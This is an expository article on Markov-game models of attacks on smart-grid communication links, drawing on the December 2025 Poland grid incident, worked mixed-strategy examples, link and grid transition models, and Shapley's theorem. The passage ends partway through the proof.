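# Markov games for attacks on smart-grid communication links: equilibrium policies and what they guarantee

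## Why model attacks on the grid's communication links as a game?

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of two opponents who act repeatedly in a situation that changes partly because of their actions and partly by chance. Researchers use such games to study the conflict between an electricity grid's operator and an attacker who interferes with the messages the operator relies on. The grid is usually a smart grid, in which meters, switches and generators exchange data with control centres over digital links so that people and software can adjust the network remotely. Someone who cannot reach a power line may still be able to block or corrupt the messages about it. No operator can guard every link all the time, so researchers use the games to work out which links to guard, how often, and under what conditions.

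### How operators see and steer the grid

Control-centre staff use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system to operate equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres away. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual layout in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). At each substation or power plant, a small industrial computer called a remote terminal unit collects sensor measurements. A central server polls these units at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The readings travel by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to the control centre, where operators see them on a screen. Commands, such as to open a breaker or lower a generator's output, go back the same way.

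Several programs at the control centre use the incoming data. The state estimator combines the measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every connection point. A second program uses the result to predict what would happen if a given line or generator failed. A third adjusts the output of power plants to match demand. Missing or wrong readings affect everything the operators compute from them.

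However, equipment in the field keeps working when it loses contact with the control centre. Protective relays, the devices that detect a fault and cut off the faulty part, are usually programmed to act without instructions from the centre. A wind farm can continue to feed power into the grid while nobody is monitoring it. Without the link, the operator cannot notice changes at the far end or respond to them.

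An attacker can interfere with a link in two ways. A blocking attack, such as jamming a radio channel, stops messages from arriving. A falsification attack replaces true messages with false ones, either measurements sent to the control centre or commands sent to the field. NIST likewise lists the blocked or delayed flow of information separately from unauthorised commands and from inaccurate information sent to operators. It describes the effects of blocking as loss of view and loss of control. False information can also lead operators to take harmful actions themselves.

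Suppose a line is carrying 20% more current than its limit. If an attacker blocks the link, the operator sees a gap or an old reading, knows that information is missing, and can telephone the substation or send a crew. If the attacker instead falsifies the reading to show 80% of the limit, nothing prompts anyone to check. A false overload reading on a healthy line can also lead an operator to disconnect customers for no reason. Blocking is easier to model, since a link either works or does not. A model of falsification also has to include what the operator believes.

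### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms across Poland, at least 30 of the country's wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the distribution grid. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by the national incident-response team, traces the loss to the substations where the farms connect to the 110-kilovolt network. These substations normally have no staff on site, and the distribution company monitors and controls them remotely. The attacker damaged their remote terminal units, which directly caused the loss of contact, and also made unreachable the communication servers that help carry messages between a substation and the distribution company. This had the same effect as a blocking attack, although the attacker disabled equipment rather than jamming a signal. Such sites commonly have a backup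 link, but it is of little use when the remote terminal unit no longer works.

The farms kept generating, and Poland's transmission system operator saw no effect on the stability of the national system. CERT Polska says the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have upset the system "during the period in question". The effect of such a loss depends on how much spare capacity the system has at the time, so it could be different on another day.

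The same attacker also tried to destroy data at a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the attempt, and the heat stayed on. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* first disclosed a further incident. At about 7:00 on the morning of 29 December, an attack hit the control systems of a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. According to the plant's staff, someone had switched the controllers into stop mode, which makes the case closer to a false command than to a blocked message. The operators got the plant running again after a short outage, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way at the time, and the company at first blamed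 the shutdown on a contractor's mistake.

In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* puts the number of people who could have lost electricity at 500,000. CERT Polska's assessment is milder. Its figure of about half a million refers to the large plant's heat customers, and it did not regard the loss of the farms as a threat to the system. Anyone modelling such an attack has to put a number on the damage, and these two official accounts of the same day differ on how severe it could have been.

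Losing the links themselves did almost no harm, and wider evidence suggests that this is normal. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, collects reports of failures in the computer systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 such failures: 88 in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour. None led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers.

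These events were not attacks, though. Among the 203 that NERC had processed, the most common root cause was poor management or organisation. Nearly half of the 220 involved the failure of the state estimator or the program that relies on it, with no suggestion that field links were down. Reporting was also partly voluntary. More importantly, most accidental failures happen in uneventful hours, because most hours on a power grid are uneventful, whereas an attacker can choose a bad moment.

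A lost link becomes harmful when the operator needs it to handle an event in the power system. If a line trips and its neighbour starts to overload, for example, the operator may have a few minutes to order a wind farm to cut its output, and that order has to travel over the link. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which a disruption of the microwave network that carries SCADA traffic leaves operators without monitoring or control. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off a cascade of failures that ends in a wide-area blackout. Each of these steps is physically ordinary. Operators also rely heavily on their links when recovering from a blackout. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the reliability body, jointly studied how losing SCADA or the connections between control centres might affect the restoration of the grid (FERC and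 NERC, 2017).

The Polish attack came during a cold spell with snowstorms, but the bad weather evidently wasn't enough to make the lost links matter. They would have mattered if the weather, or anything else, had caused a fault that operators could deal with only through those substations, and that doesn't seem to have happened. The attack is therefore good evidence that losing a link can do little harm. It provides little evidence of the harm when a physical event and a lost link coincide, which is the combination the grid games concentrate on.

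### A game with a single stage

Suppose such an event is in progress. A storm has taken out a line, and the operator is managing the consequences through two links, A and B. Losing link A would leave, say, 10 megawatt-hours of electricity undelivered, and losing link B would leave 4. The attacker can hit one link, and the defender can protect one, perhaps by moving its traffic to a reserve channel. An attack succeeds unless the defender has protected that link. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

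| Cost to the defender | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects A | 0 | 4 |
| Defender protects B | 10 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that the defender's loss counts as the attacker's gain. A single table of losses therefore describes both sides' interests, since the defender wants the loss to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. This is a fair approximation for an attacker who only wants to do damage. CERT Polska, for example, judged the aims of the December attacks to be purely destructive and compared the attacks to arson. The approximation fits a blackmailer less well, since he wants to be paid and may prefer that the damage not happen.

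No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always has a reason to switch. If the defender protects A, the more valuable link, an attacker who expects this will hit B, causing a loss of 4. If the defender anticipates this and protects B, the attacker does better to switch to A, and the loss rises to 10. The defender then wants to go back to protecting A, and the cycle repeats.

The way out is to choose at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that the defender protects A, so that 1 − p is the probability of protecting B. If the attacker hits A, the defender loses 10 whenever A is unprotected, which gives an expected cost of 10(1 − p). If the attacker hits B, the expected cost is 4p. Raising p makes an attack on A less damaging and an attack on B more so. The defender has to reckon with whichever is worse,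 and the larger of the two costs is as small as possible at the point where they are equal:

10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14 = 5/7.

The defender should protect A with probability 5/7. Either attack then has an expected loss of 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86, and no choice by the attacker can raise it.

The attacker can make a similar calculation. Let q be the probability of attacking A. If the defender protects A, only attacks on B cause a loss, and the expected loss is 4(1 − q). If the defender protects B, the expected loss is 10q. The attacker wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, which again means making them equal: 4(1 − q) = 10q, so q = 2/7. The expected loss is again 40/14, or about 2.86, and the attacker can guarantee this average whatever the defender does.

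The attacker spends most of the time, five rounds in seven, on the less valuable link because the defender is usually guarding the other one. For any two losses a and b, the same algebra shows that the defender protects the first link with probability a/(a + b), the attacker attacks it with probability b/(a + b), and the expected loss is ab/(a + b). If the loss from A rose from 10 to 100, the defender would protect it about 96% of the time, and the expected loss would rise only to 3.85. It can never reach 4, the loss from always guarding A and leaving B open.

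The defender's mixture is a maximin policy, the policy with the best worst-case result. The name comes from games scored in gains, where a cautious player maximises the minimum gain. With costs, the same player minimises the maximum cost. Here the defender's best worst case and the attacker's best worst case turn out to be the same number, and this is no accident of the example. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two agree in every zero-sum game between two players who each have a finite number of actions, provided that both may use mixed strategies. If C(p, q) stands for the expected cost, his minimax theorem reads

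min over p of max over q of C(p, q) = max over q of min over p of C(p, q).

The left-hand side is the lowest expected cost that the defender can guarantee, and the right-hand side is the highest that the attacker can force. This common number is the value of the game. In this example the two sides differ without randomisation, because a fixed choice lets the defender guarantee a cost of at most 4 and the attacker a cost of at least 0. With randomisation, both sides equal 2.86.

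The two mixtures also form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. To see why, write out the expected cost for any p and q:

C(p, q) = 4p(1 − q) + 10(1 − p)q = 4p + 10q − 14pq.

When p = 5/7, the terms in q cancel and the expected loss is again 20/7, or about 2.86, whatever the attacker does. When q = 2/7, the terms in p cancel in the same way. Each side is then indifferent between its own options, but still has a reason to keep to the mixture, because the opponent can exploit a departure from it. If the defender protects A only half the time, an attacker who notices and attacks A raises the expected loss to 5. If the defender protects A 90% of the time, attacks on B raise it to 3.6.

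The expected cost of 2.86 is an average, and no single round has that cost. When both sides play their equilibrium mixtures, the attacker hits a protected link in 20 of every 49 rounds on average, and the cost is 0. The defender loses B in 25 rounds and loses A, at a cost of 10, in the other 4, or about 8%. An operator can therefore follow a sound policy and still lose A by protecting B in a round when the attacker hits A.

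The result also depends on the attacker not knowing which link is protected before striking. If the attacker can see this, randomising achieves nothing, and the defender does best to protect A and accept a loss of 4 per round, which is 1.14 more than when the choice is secret.

Unlike the usual methods of reliability engineering, a game accounts for how the attacker responds to the defence. An engineer who treats attacks like lightning strikes would estimate how often each link is attacked and protect the one with the larger expected loss. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that past records show attacks falling equally on A and B. Protecting A then gives an expected loss of 2 and protecting B an expected loss of 5, so the engineer protects A every time. Lightning would keep striking at the old rate, but an attacker who observes this practice moves every attack to B, and the expected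 loss rises to 4, 40% above the value of the game. The records were accurate, but they were made before the attacker responded to the defence.

### Where the single stage falls short

The A/B game begins with a disturbance already under way and ends after one move by each side. In a real attack on a grid, what happens before and after that exchange also matters. CERT Polska's reconstruction of the attack on the smaller Polish plant shows that the attacker was active from about 5:30 until 10:10 in the morning, and that the operators began recovery work at about 7:30, with the attacker still in the network. The attacker had also made seven communication servers and three network switches unreachable, which CERT Polska reads as an attempt to slow the repairs. This would make little sense in a one-stage game, which has no later stage for a delay to affect.

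Timing also changes the calculation. Losing link A on a calm day might do almost no damage, so a single-stage game played that day would have a value near zero, and the operator would have little reason to protect anything. But a link that goes down on Monday may still be down when a storm arrives on Tuesday, and the operator then loses the 10 before either side moves again. The operator's choices also affect later stages. A crew that restores A today is not available to strengthen B, and reserve capacity used up in one disturbance may not be available for the next.

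A Markov game deals with this by adding a state, which describes which links work and what condition the power system is in, and the probabilities that each pair of actions will lead to each possible next state. The A/B table then becomes the game for one of several states. Each entry now adds the immediate harm to the operator from losing a link to the expected harm from continuing in the state that results.

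## How are states, actions and transitions defined when link attacks and physical events interact?

Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, by Attia and Oliu-Barton, calls them the first general dynamic model of a game. Ma, Yau and colleagues (2013) used them for power grids in *Markov Game Analysis for Attack-Defense of Power Networks Under Possible Misinformation* because earlier work had treated an attack on the grid as a one-time event. Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Game Approach to Cyber-Physical Security with Applications to Smart Grid*, applied them to the devices that send data to the control centre. Adding natural failures and a power system whose condition also changes from stage to stage to that model makes it possible to study attacks and physical events together.

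### The parts of the game

Mertens and Neyman, in *Stochastic games have a value*, describe a single stage of such a game. Both players see the current state and each chooses an action. The state and the two actions then determine the payment and the probabilities of the next state. As in the A/B game, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own. The whole game is a tuple of six parts,

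(S, U, W, P, c, γ),

where S is the set of states, U the defender's set of actions, W the attacker's set of actions, P the transition law, c the stage cost and γ the discount factor.

Each state is a pair s = (x, y). The first part, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), gives the status of each of the n communication links, with xᵢ = 1 if link i works and xᵢ = 0 if it does not. The second part, y, gives the physical condition of the grid, such as which lines are out and what the weather is. With two links and three physical conditions (normal, disturbance, outage), there are 4 × 3 = 12 states. The A/B table describes one of them, with both links working during a disturbance.

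The defender's action is a vector d = (d₁, …, dₙ), where dᵢ = 1 means defending link i, and the attacker's action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) marks the links to attack in the same way. Budgets limit the defender to at most m links per stage and the attacker to at most k. Without a budget, the defender would protect every link. Even with only 12 links and a budget of two, each side has 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 possible actions, so the cost table for a single state has 6,241 entries. The budgets reset at every stage, so the model can represent a stock of spare parts that runs down over a week only if the state includes the amount left.

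The transition law P(s′ | s, a, d) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The stage cost c(s, a, d) is the expected harm to the defender during the stage, measured in megawatt-hours not delivered or in money. Some models also include the price of the actions. *Markov Game for Securing Wide-Area Damping Control against False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Zenelis and colleagues, 2021) counts both sides' spending on security in the cost and still treats the game as zero-sum. *Threat Assessment for Multistage Cyber Attacks in Smart Grid Communication Networks* (He, 2017) drops the zero-sum assumption because money that an attacker spends is not money that the operator gains. This problem does not arise if c covers only harm to the grid.

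The discount factor γ turns a stream of stage costs into one number, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a loss ten stages from now counts for about 35% of the same loss today. γ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each stage. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley's original games end with probability 1. A game with a 10% chance of ending after each stage has the same expected total cost as an endless game with γ = 0.9. A grid game could end when the attacker gives up or the operator removes him from the network.

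### How a link fails and recovers

Take one link and drop the index i. Four probabilities describe it:

- μ, that an attack on the link succeeds if nothing stops it
- λ, that a defence works
- f, that a working link fails by itself during a stage
- r, that a failed link comes back without special effort by the defender

A working link survives the stage if it neither breaks down naturally nor falls to an attack. An attack on an undefended link succeeds with probability μ. On a defended link the defence has to fail as well, so the probability is μ(1 − λ). The expression aμ(1 − λd) covers both cases, and it is zero when there is no attack. If natural failures and attacks are independent, a working link therefore fails with probability

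1 − (1 − f)(1 − aμ(1 − λd)).

A failed link returns if someone or something repairs it and no new attack succeeds in the meantime. This has probability

(1 − aμ)(1 − (1 − r)(1 − λd)).

Setting f = r = 0 gives the transition law that Guo and colleagues use, in which links fail only through attacks and recover only when the defender picks them. In their model, the defender has a single action, which protects a link if it is working and repairs it if it is broken.

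Suppose that μ = 0.8, λ = 0.5, f = 0.01 and r = 0.2. If a working link is attacked and defended, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The link survives with probability (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.594 and fails with probability 0.406. The probabilities for the other cases are calculated the same way.

| During the stage | Working link fails | Failed link returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side acts on the link | 0.010 | 0.20 |
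| Only the defender acts | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Only the attacker acts | 0.802 | 0.04 |
| Both act | 0.406 | 0.12 |

The last column shows why an attacker might attack a link that is already down. A failed link takes five stages on average to recover if both sides leave it alone, but 25 if the attacker keeps attacking it and the defender does nothing. CERT Polska suspected that the attacker at the smaller Polish heat and power plant was likewise trying to slow down the repairs.

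Guo and colleagues assume that once the players have chosen their actions, each link fails or recovers independently of the others, so the probabilities multiply. If links A and B both work, and the attacker hits A while the defender protects B, the chance of losing A and keeping B is 0.802 × 0.99, or about 79%.

A status of 0 or 1 does not distinguish a blocked link from a falsified one. Guo and colleagues define a failed node as one that sends corrupt data, so their 0 means falsification. A model with both kinds of attack needs three values: working, blocked and falsified. A successful attack then moves the link to blocked or falsified, depending on the attacker's choice, while a natural failure usually blocks it. The repair probability r should also differ between the two, because for a falsified link it is close to zero until someone notices the deception.

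### How the power system changes

The physical condition follows its own transition law, which depends on the links. It is convenient to let the links change first within each stage and the power system second:

P(x′, y′ | x, y, a, d) = L(x′ | x, y, a, d) × H(y′ | y, x′).

L is the product of the single-link probabilities. H gives the probability of each new physical condition, given the old condition and the links that remain after the attack. The links change before the physical condition does, so an attack can do physical damage in the same stage.

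The next table gives invented values of H for a grid with one important link. Each entry is the probability that the grid is in an outage at the end of the stage. A normal grid also has a 5% chance of a disturbance, such as an overloaded line, whatever the status of the link. Otherwise, the grid ends the stage in the normal state.

| Condition at the start | Link works | Link blocked | Link carries false messages |
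|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Disturbance | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Outage | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the top row, blocking the link makes no difference. This was the case for the Polish wind and solar farms and for most of the failures in NERC's records. But an attack in calm conditions can still raise the chance of an outage later. Suppose the attacker attacks the undefended link while the grid is normal, a line becomes overloaded at the end of that stage, and neither side acts on the link in the next stage. The link is down with probability 0.802 after the attack and with probability 0.64 one stage later. The chance that the overload turns into an outage is then 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 42%, compared with 11% without the attack.

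Real values of H have to come from records or, more often, from simulation. If a stage lasts an hour, a chain of physical failures can occur within one transition. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) models such failures for a single attack. The attacker disables k components, and the grid's automatic protection disables k′ more in response. The paper computes these induced failures separately from the attacker's and defender's choices. A Markov game would need the same calculation for every physical condition and every set of lost links.

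When a power line fails, electricity reroutes itself over parallel paths, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*). For overloads on a power grid, it is therefore doubtful that H can be simplified by assuming that failures spread only between neighbours. *Distributed and Optimal Resilient Planning of Large-Scale Interdependent Critical Infrastructures* (Huang, Chen and Zhu, 2018) makes this assumption for a joint power and subway network, where the chance that a component fails depends on its own state and the states of the components connected to it. The assumption may be reasonable for the subway, where one closed station disrupts the next.

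### Four kinds of coupling

**A lost link worsens or prolongs an outage.** This coupling enters through H and appears in the table as the difference between the first two columns. A disturbance is six times as likely to become an outage when the link is blocked. If the link stays blocked, an outage lasts five stages on average instead of two.

Korkali and colleagues simulated this mechanism on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. After a random failure, the control centre could order quick cuts in supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines, but only at nodes it could reach through the communication network. They varied the share of power nodes that had a communication link. More links made the grid more robust in two of their three versions of the smart grid, including one in which power outages could disable communication nodes. The exception was the version in which generators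 and loads shut down as soon as their communication node failed, which they say departs substantially from how the industry designs such systems. H should therefore include the benefits of a working link, because a model that includes only the ways failures spread would make cutting every link in advance look like a sensible defence.

**A storm or outage disables links.** The physical condition affects L by making f and r functions of y. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) points out that the dependence goes both ways, since communication equipment needs electricity and grid equipment needs control signals to run safely. In a simple model by Korkali and colleagues, a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local load that the grid has had to drop, so losing half the load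 gives a failure probability of 0.5. In another version, the nodes have reliable batteries, which removes the coupling. Outages can also lower r by slowing repairs. Huang and colleagues note that maintenance workers take longer to reach the fault when a power cut closes the subway.

Suppose a storm raises f from 0.01 to 0.3. An undefended link under attack then fails with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86, compared with 0.80 in calm weather. The attack raises the failure probability by only 56 percentage points, instead of 79, because the storm might have disabled the link anyway. Whether it is better to attack during a storm depends on how much more the link is worth then.

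Weather also makes links fail together. If one stage in ten is stormy, a link with no attacker near it fails in 3.9% of stages. Two such links both fail in 0.91% of stages because they share the same weather, six times the rate of about 0.15% expected if they failed independently. This matters to an operator who relies on a backup link, and the model can include it only if the weather is part of y.

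**A false message causes an outage.** The 0.25 in the top right corner of the table represents this case, in which a working grid fails because someone acts on bad data. *Adaptive Defending Strategy for Smart Grid Attacks* (Hao, Kang and colleagues, 2014) models false voltage readings that lead a voltage regulator to do the wrong thing, so that the grid has to cut off customers. It includes the damage in the stage cost, measured as the amount of load lost. Liu and colleagues similarly model false control signals to generators and include the loss of stability in the cost.

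A modeller can put this coupling into the cost or into the transition law. If it enters only through the cost, the harm ends with the stage, which is good enough for a false trip that the operator reverses within minutes. An outage that lasts into the next stage should be modelled in the transition law, where the attack moves the grid to a worse state. The grid may take several stages to recover from that state, and other attacks may do more damage in the meantime.

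**A false message hides an outage.** The operator could fix the problem but does not know about it. This also enters through H, whose bottom-right entry of 0.95 corresponds to an average outage of 20 stages if nobody discovers the deception. In *Moving-Target Defense for Detecting Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids* (2019), an attacker disconnects a line and hides this with false data. The defender can expose the false data by altering the electrical properties of selected lines. If the operator detects the attack, he can quickly reclose the circuit breaker and prevent further damage. Otherwise, the power shifts to other lines, and every line pushed over its thermal limit is damaged and disconnects as well. A later version, *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* (2020), keeps this rule and makes the game zero-sum.

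A hidden outage also violates Mertens and Neyman's definition of the game, in which both players observe the state. A model that follows this definition can give a falsified link a low chance of repair, but representing an operator who is unsure whether the link has been falsified requires a game with hidden states.

### The interdependence matrix

A popular shortcut leaves y out of the state and puts all physical effects into the cost. Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, introduced it for a game with a single stage, and Guo and colleagues carried it over to a Markov game. The central object is a matrix B with one row for each cyber node, meaning a device that sends data, and one column for each physical component, such as a transmission line. Its entry bᵢⱼ is the probability that component j fails when cyber node i does, where failure of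 the node means that it sends corrupt data. If node i has failed with probability pᵢ, component j fails with probability

qⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ pᵢ.

Once the state is known, each pᵢ is simply 0 or 1. If losing component j costs ρⱼ per stage, the expected stage cost is

c(s, a, d) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) × Σⱼ ρⱼ qⱼ(s′),

where the outer sum runs over all possible next states s′.

Sanjab and Saad's example has 12 cyber nodes and six transmission lines. The control centre uses data from all 12 nodes to decide whether to disconnect a line, but gives more weight to the two nodes attached to that line, which have entries of 0.25 each, than to the other ten, which have entries of 0.05 each. Suppose the attacker corrupts both nodes on one line and losing any line costs $1,000. That line trips with probability 0.5, adding $500 to the expected cost. Each of the other five trips with probability 0.1, adding another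 $500 in total. Half of the expected loss therefore comes from lines the attacker did not target, and this half depends entirely on the 0.05 entries. With μ = 0.8 for the pair and no natural failures, the expected stage cost of the attack is $800. It falls to $400 if the defender protects the pair with λ = 0.5.

Sanjab and Saad offer these entries only as a numerical example and say other values would have worked as well. The entries in each column add up to 1. Ordinary conditional probabilities would not have to, although Guo and colleagues call the rule obvious. For example, if two devices could each trip a line with certainty, their entries would add up to 2. The rule makes sense if the control centre in effect relies on one node at a time, chosen at random with weights bᵢⱼ. It fits less well if the control centre compares readings and acts only when two nodes agree, because then one corrupt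 node has no effect but two have a large one, and no choice of entries in B can produce that pattern.

Leaving out y also removes three of the four couplings from Guo and colleagues' game, so that only the false message that causes an outage remains. A line is at risk for exactly as long as the nodes that report on it are corrupt. It never stays out after they recover, and its loss never disables a link. The matrix is also the same on a quiet night and during a heat wave. Sanjab and Saad point out that operators run the grid to survive the loss of any one component, so a single false trip under low stress mostly means more expensive generation. Under high stress, the same trip might start a cascade. One remedy is to let B and the costs ρⱼ depend on y, and to use qⱼ as the probability that component j is out in the next state. The matrix can then be used to calculate part of H.

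### What the state has to contain

All of these models have the Markov property. In Neyman's definition of a Markov chain, this means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. In a Markov game, it depends on the present state and the two players' current actions. Anything else that affects the future must be included in the state or left out of the model.

Neither the links nor the power system satisfies this condition alone, because a storm may bring down a link and a failed link may prolong an outage. *Power Cyber-Physical System Risk Area Prediction Using Dependent Markov Chain* (2020) concludes that a single Markov chain no longer works for a coupled grid, and joins a cyber chain to a physical chain. The pair (x, y) serves the same purpose. Once both players fix stationary policies, the pair is again one ordinary Markov chain, with more states.

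Tracking repair progress can greatly increase the number of states. With r = 0.2, a failed link has a 20% chance of being restored in the next stage, however long ago the crew set out. If a repair instead takes exactly five stages, the state must include how many are left. Each link then has six possible statuses instead of two, and ten links have about 60 million combinations instead of 1,024. If crews are scarce, the state must also include their locations.

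Batteries have the same effect. A communication site with eight hours of backup power fails eight hours after the grid does, so a model with hourly stages has to track nine levels of charge. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026), a Markov game for small local grids, each grid's observation includes the charge of its batteries and whether the grid is cut off from the others. Because charge varies continuously, no table could list every transition, so the paper uses a power-flow simulation together with a model of the false data.

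The attacker's preparation is harder to include. In He's account, an attack has five steps, from gathering information to the final penetration, and in one of them the intruder stays hidden while getting ready. The attacker's progress through these steps clearly affects what happens next. Tracking it takes only one more state variable, but the operator cannot observe that variable. A model that omits it, as Guo and colleagues' does, assumes that an attacker can strike any link at any stage with the same chance of success.

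If the state leaves out a variable that affects transitions, the model averages over its effect, and an attacker can exploit that average. Suppose that a failed link returns with probability 0.4 when a repair crew is free and 0 when the crews are busy, and that crews are free half the time. The value of r estimated from records would be 0.2, and a model without crews would use it in every state. This would be roughly right for accidents, but an attacker who waits until the crews are busy faces r = 0, a case the operator's model does not include.

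Every addition to the model makes the game harder to solve. Huang and colleagues found that a system of 15 nodes, each either working or failed, was already too large for exact methods. It has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states, and the same number of actions because they allow repairs on any set of nodes. A modeller therefore has to include only the few things whose timing an attacker could use.

### Games with one player or one state

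Without the attacker, the model becomes a Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker faces only chance. Huang and colleagues use one to plan repairs. Their states and transition probabilities resemble those of a grid game, but failures occur at random or spread from connected components, with no attacker timing them to do the most damage. The solution is a fixed list of nodes to repair in each state. There is no reason to randomise, because no opponent is trying to predict the repairs.

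An operator could fit attacks into this scheme by estimating how often each link is attacked in each state and treating those frequencies as fixed, but this approach fails once the attacker adapts. The attack variable a in the link formula would become a frequency between 0 and 1, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same. The engineer who always protected link A used the same reasoning, which failed for the same reason, but here it is applied over many stages.

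A repeated game keeps both players but has no changing state, and Hao and colleagues describe it as a Markov game with one state. Suppose the operator and the attacker played the A/B game every day with the same losses, and every link were restored by the next morning, so that no attack made the next one easier. Each day would then have a value of 2.86. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total would be 2.86/(1 − 0.9), or about 28.6, and each side could use the same mixture every day.

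Adding states does not change this by itself. Suppose the losses vary with each day's weather, but the links still recover every night. The players would need a different mixture for each kind of weather, but each mixture would solve that day's table alone, since nothing they did could affect tomorrow. Looking ahead helps only when P depends on a and d, as it does when a link lost today may still be down tomorrow.

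## What is an equilibrium policy, and how is it computed?

Each table entry now includes the expected cost of continuing. That cost depends on how both sides will play later, and their later play depends on tables that contain the same unknown costs. Despite this circularity, exactly one set of expected costs solves the problem when the game is zero-sum and future costs are discounted.

A policy is a player's complete plan for the game. In its most general form, it gives a mixed strategy for every possible history of states and actions. Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* also defines two simpler kinds. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the number of the stage, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. As with mixed strategies in the single-stage game, two policies are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, even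 to one that uses the whole history.

### The A/B game with two states

Suppose the grid is either calm (N) or disturbed (D). In both states, the two sides follow the rules of the single-stage A/B game. Both links are restored at the start of each stage, so the state records only the grid's physical condition. A successful attack makes a disturbance more likely to start, or to continue if there already is one. The discount factor is 0.9.

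| | Calm (N) | Disturbed (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing link A | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of losing link B | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that the next state is D if the attack fails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the next state is D if the attack succeeds | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Let v(N) and v(D) be the defender's expected total losses from states N and D onwards when both sides play as well as they can. These numbers enter the tables as unknowns. If an attack fails in D, the defender loses nothing now and expects to lose 0.9 × [0.8 v(N) + 0.2 v(D)] later. If the attacker takes out link A, the total is 10 + 0.9 × [0.3 v(N) + 0.7 v(D)]. Filling in the other entries in the same way gives one table for each state, and the value of each table must equal that state's v.

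### Shapley's theorem

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that this requirement always has a single solution. Take any zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. For each state s, build a table with the entries

Q(s, a, d) = c(s, a, d) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Write val for the value of a table in von Neumann's sense. The theorem states that exactly one list of numbers v satisfies

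v(s) = val Q(s, ·, ·) for every state s,

and that v(s) is the value of the whole game when it starts in s. Both players also have optimal stationary policies. To find one, a player solves the table for each state and uses that mixture whenever the game is in that state.

This result is strong because the players could also use plans that depend on the past. For example, an operator could guard link A more often after two attacks on it in a row. The theorem implies that no such plan has a better worst-case result than the best policy that ignores the past.

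### Why it is true

*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) goes through the original proof, in which the game has at least some fixed probability of ending at every stage. The version here uses the discount factor γ instead.

The proof first shows that if matching entries of two tables differ by at most ε, then the values of the tables also differ by at most ε. Suppose the defender plays the second table with the mixture that is best for the first. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's expected loss is at most ε higher than it would be in the first table, so the second table's value is at most ε higher than the first's. Swapping the tables shows that the first value is at most ε higher than the second.

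Now start with any guess v for the costs of continuing, put it into the tables, and work out their values. This gives a new list, Tv, with

(Tv)(s) = val [c(s, a, d) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′)].

T is known as the Shapley operator. Suppose two people start from different guesses, v and w, which are never more than 10 apart in any state. Their tables contain the same stage costs, so the entries differ only in the part that concerns the future. That part is γ times an average of the guesses, and an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. With γ = 0.9 the entries are therefore at most 9 apart, and by the fact about tables so are the new values. In general,

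max over s of |(Tv)(s) − (Tw)(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |v(s) − w(s)|.

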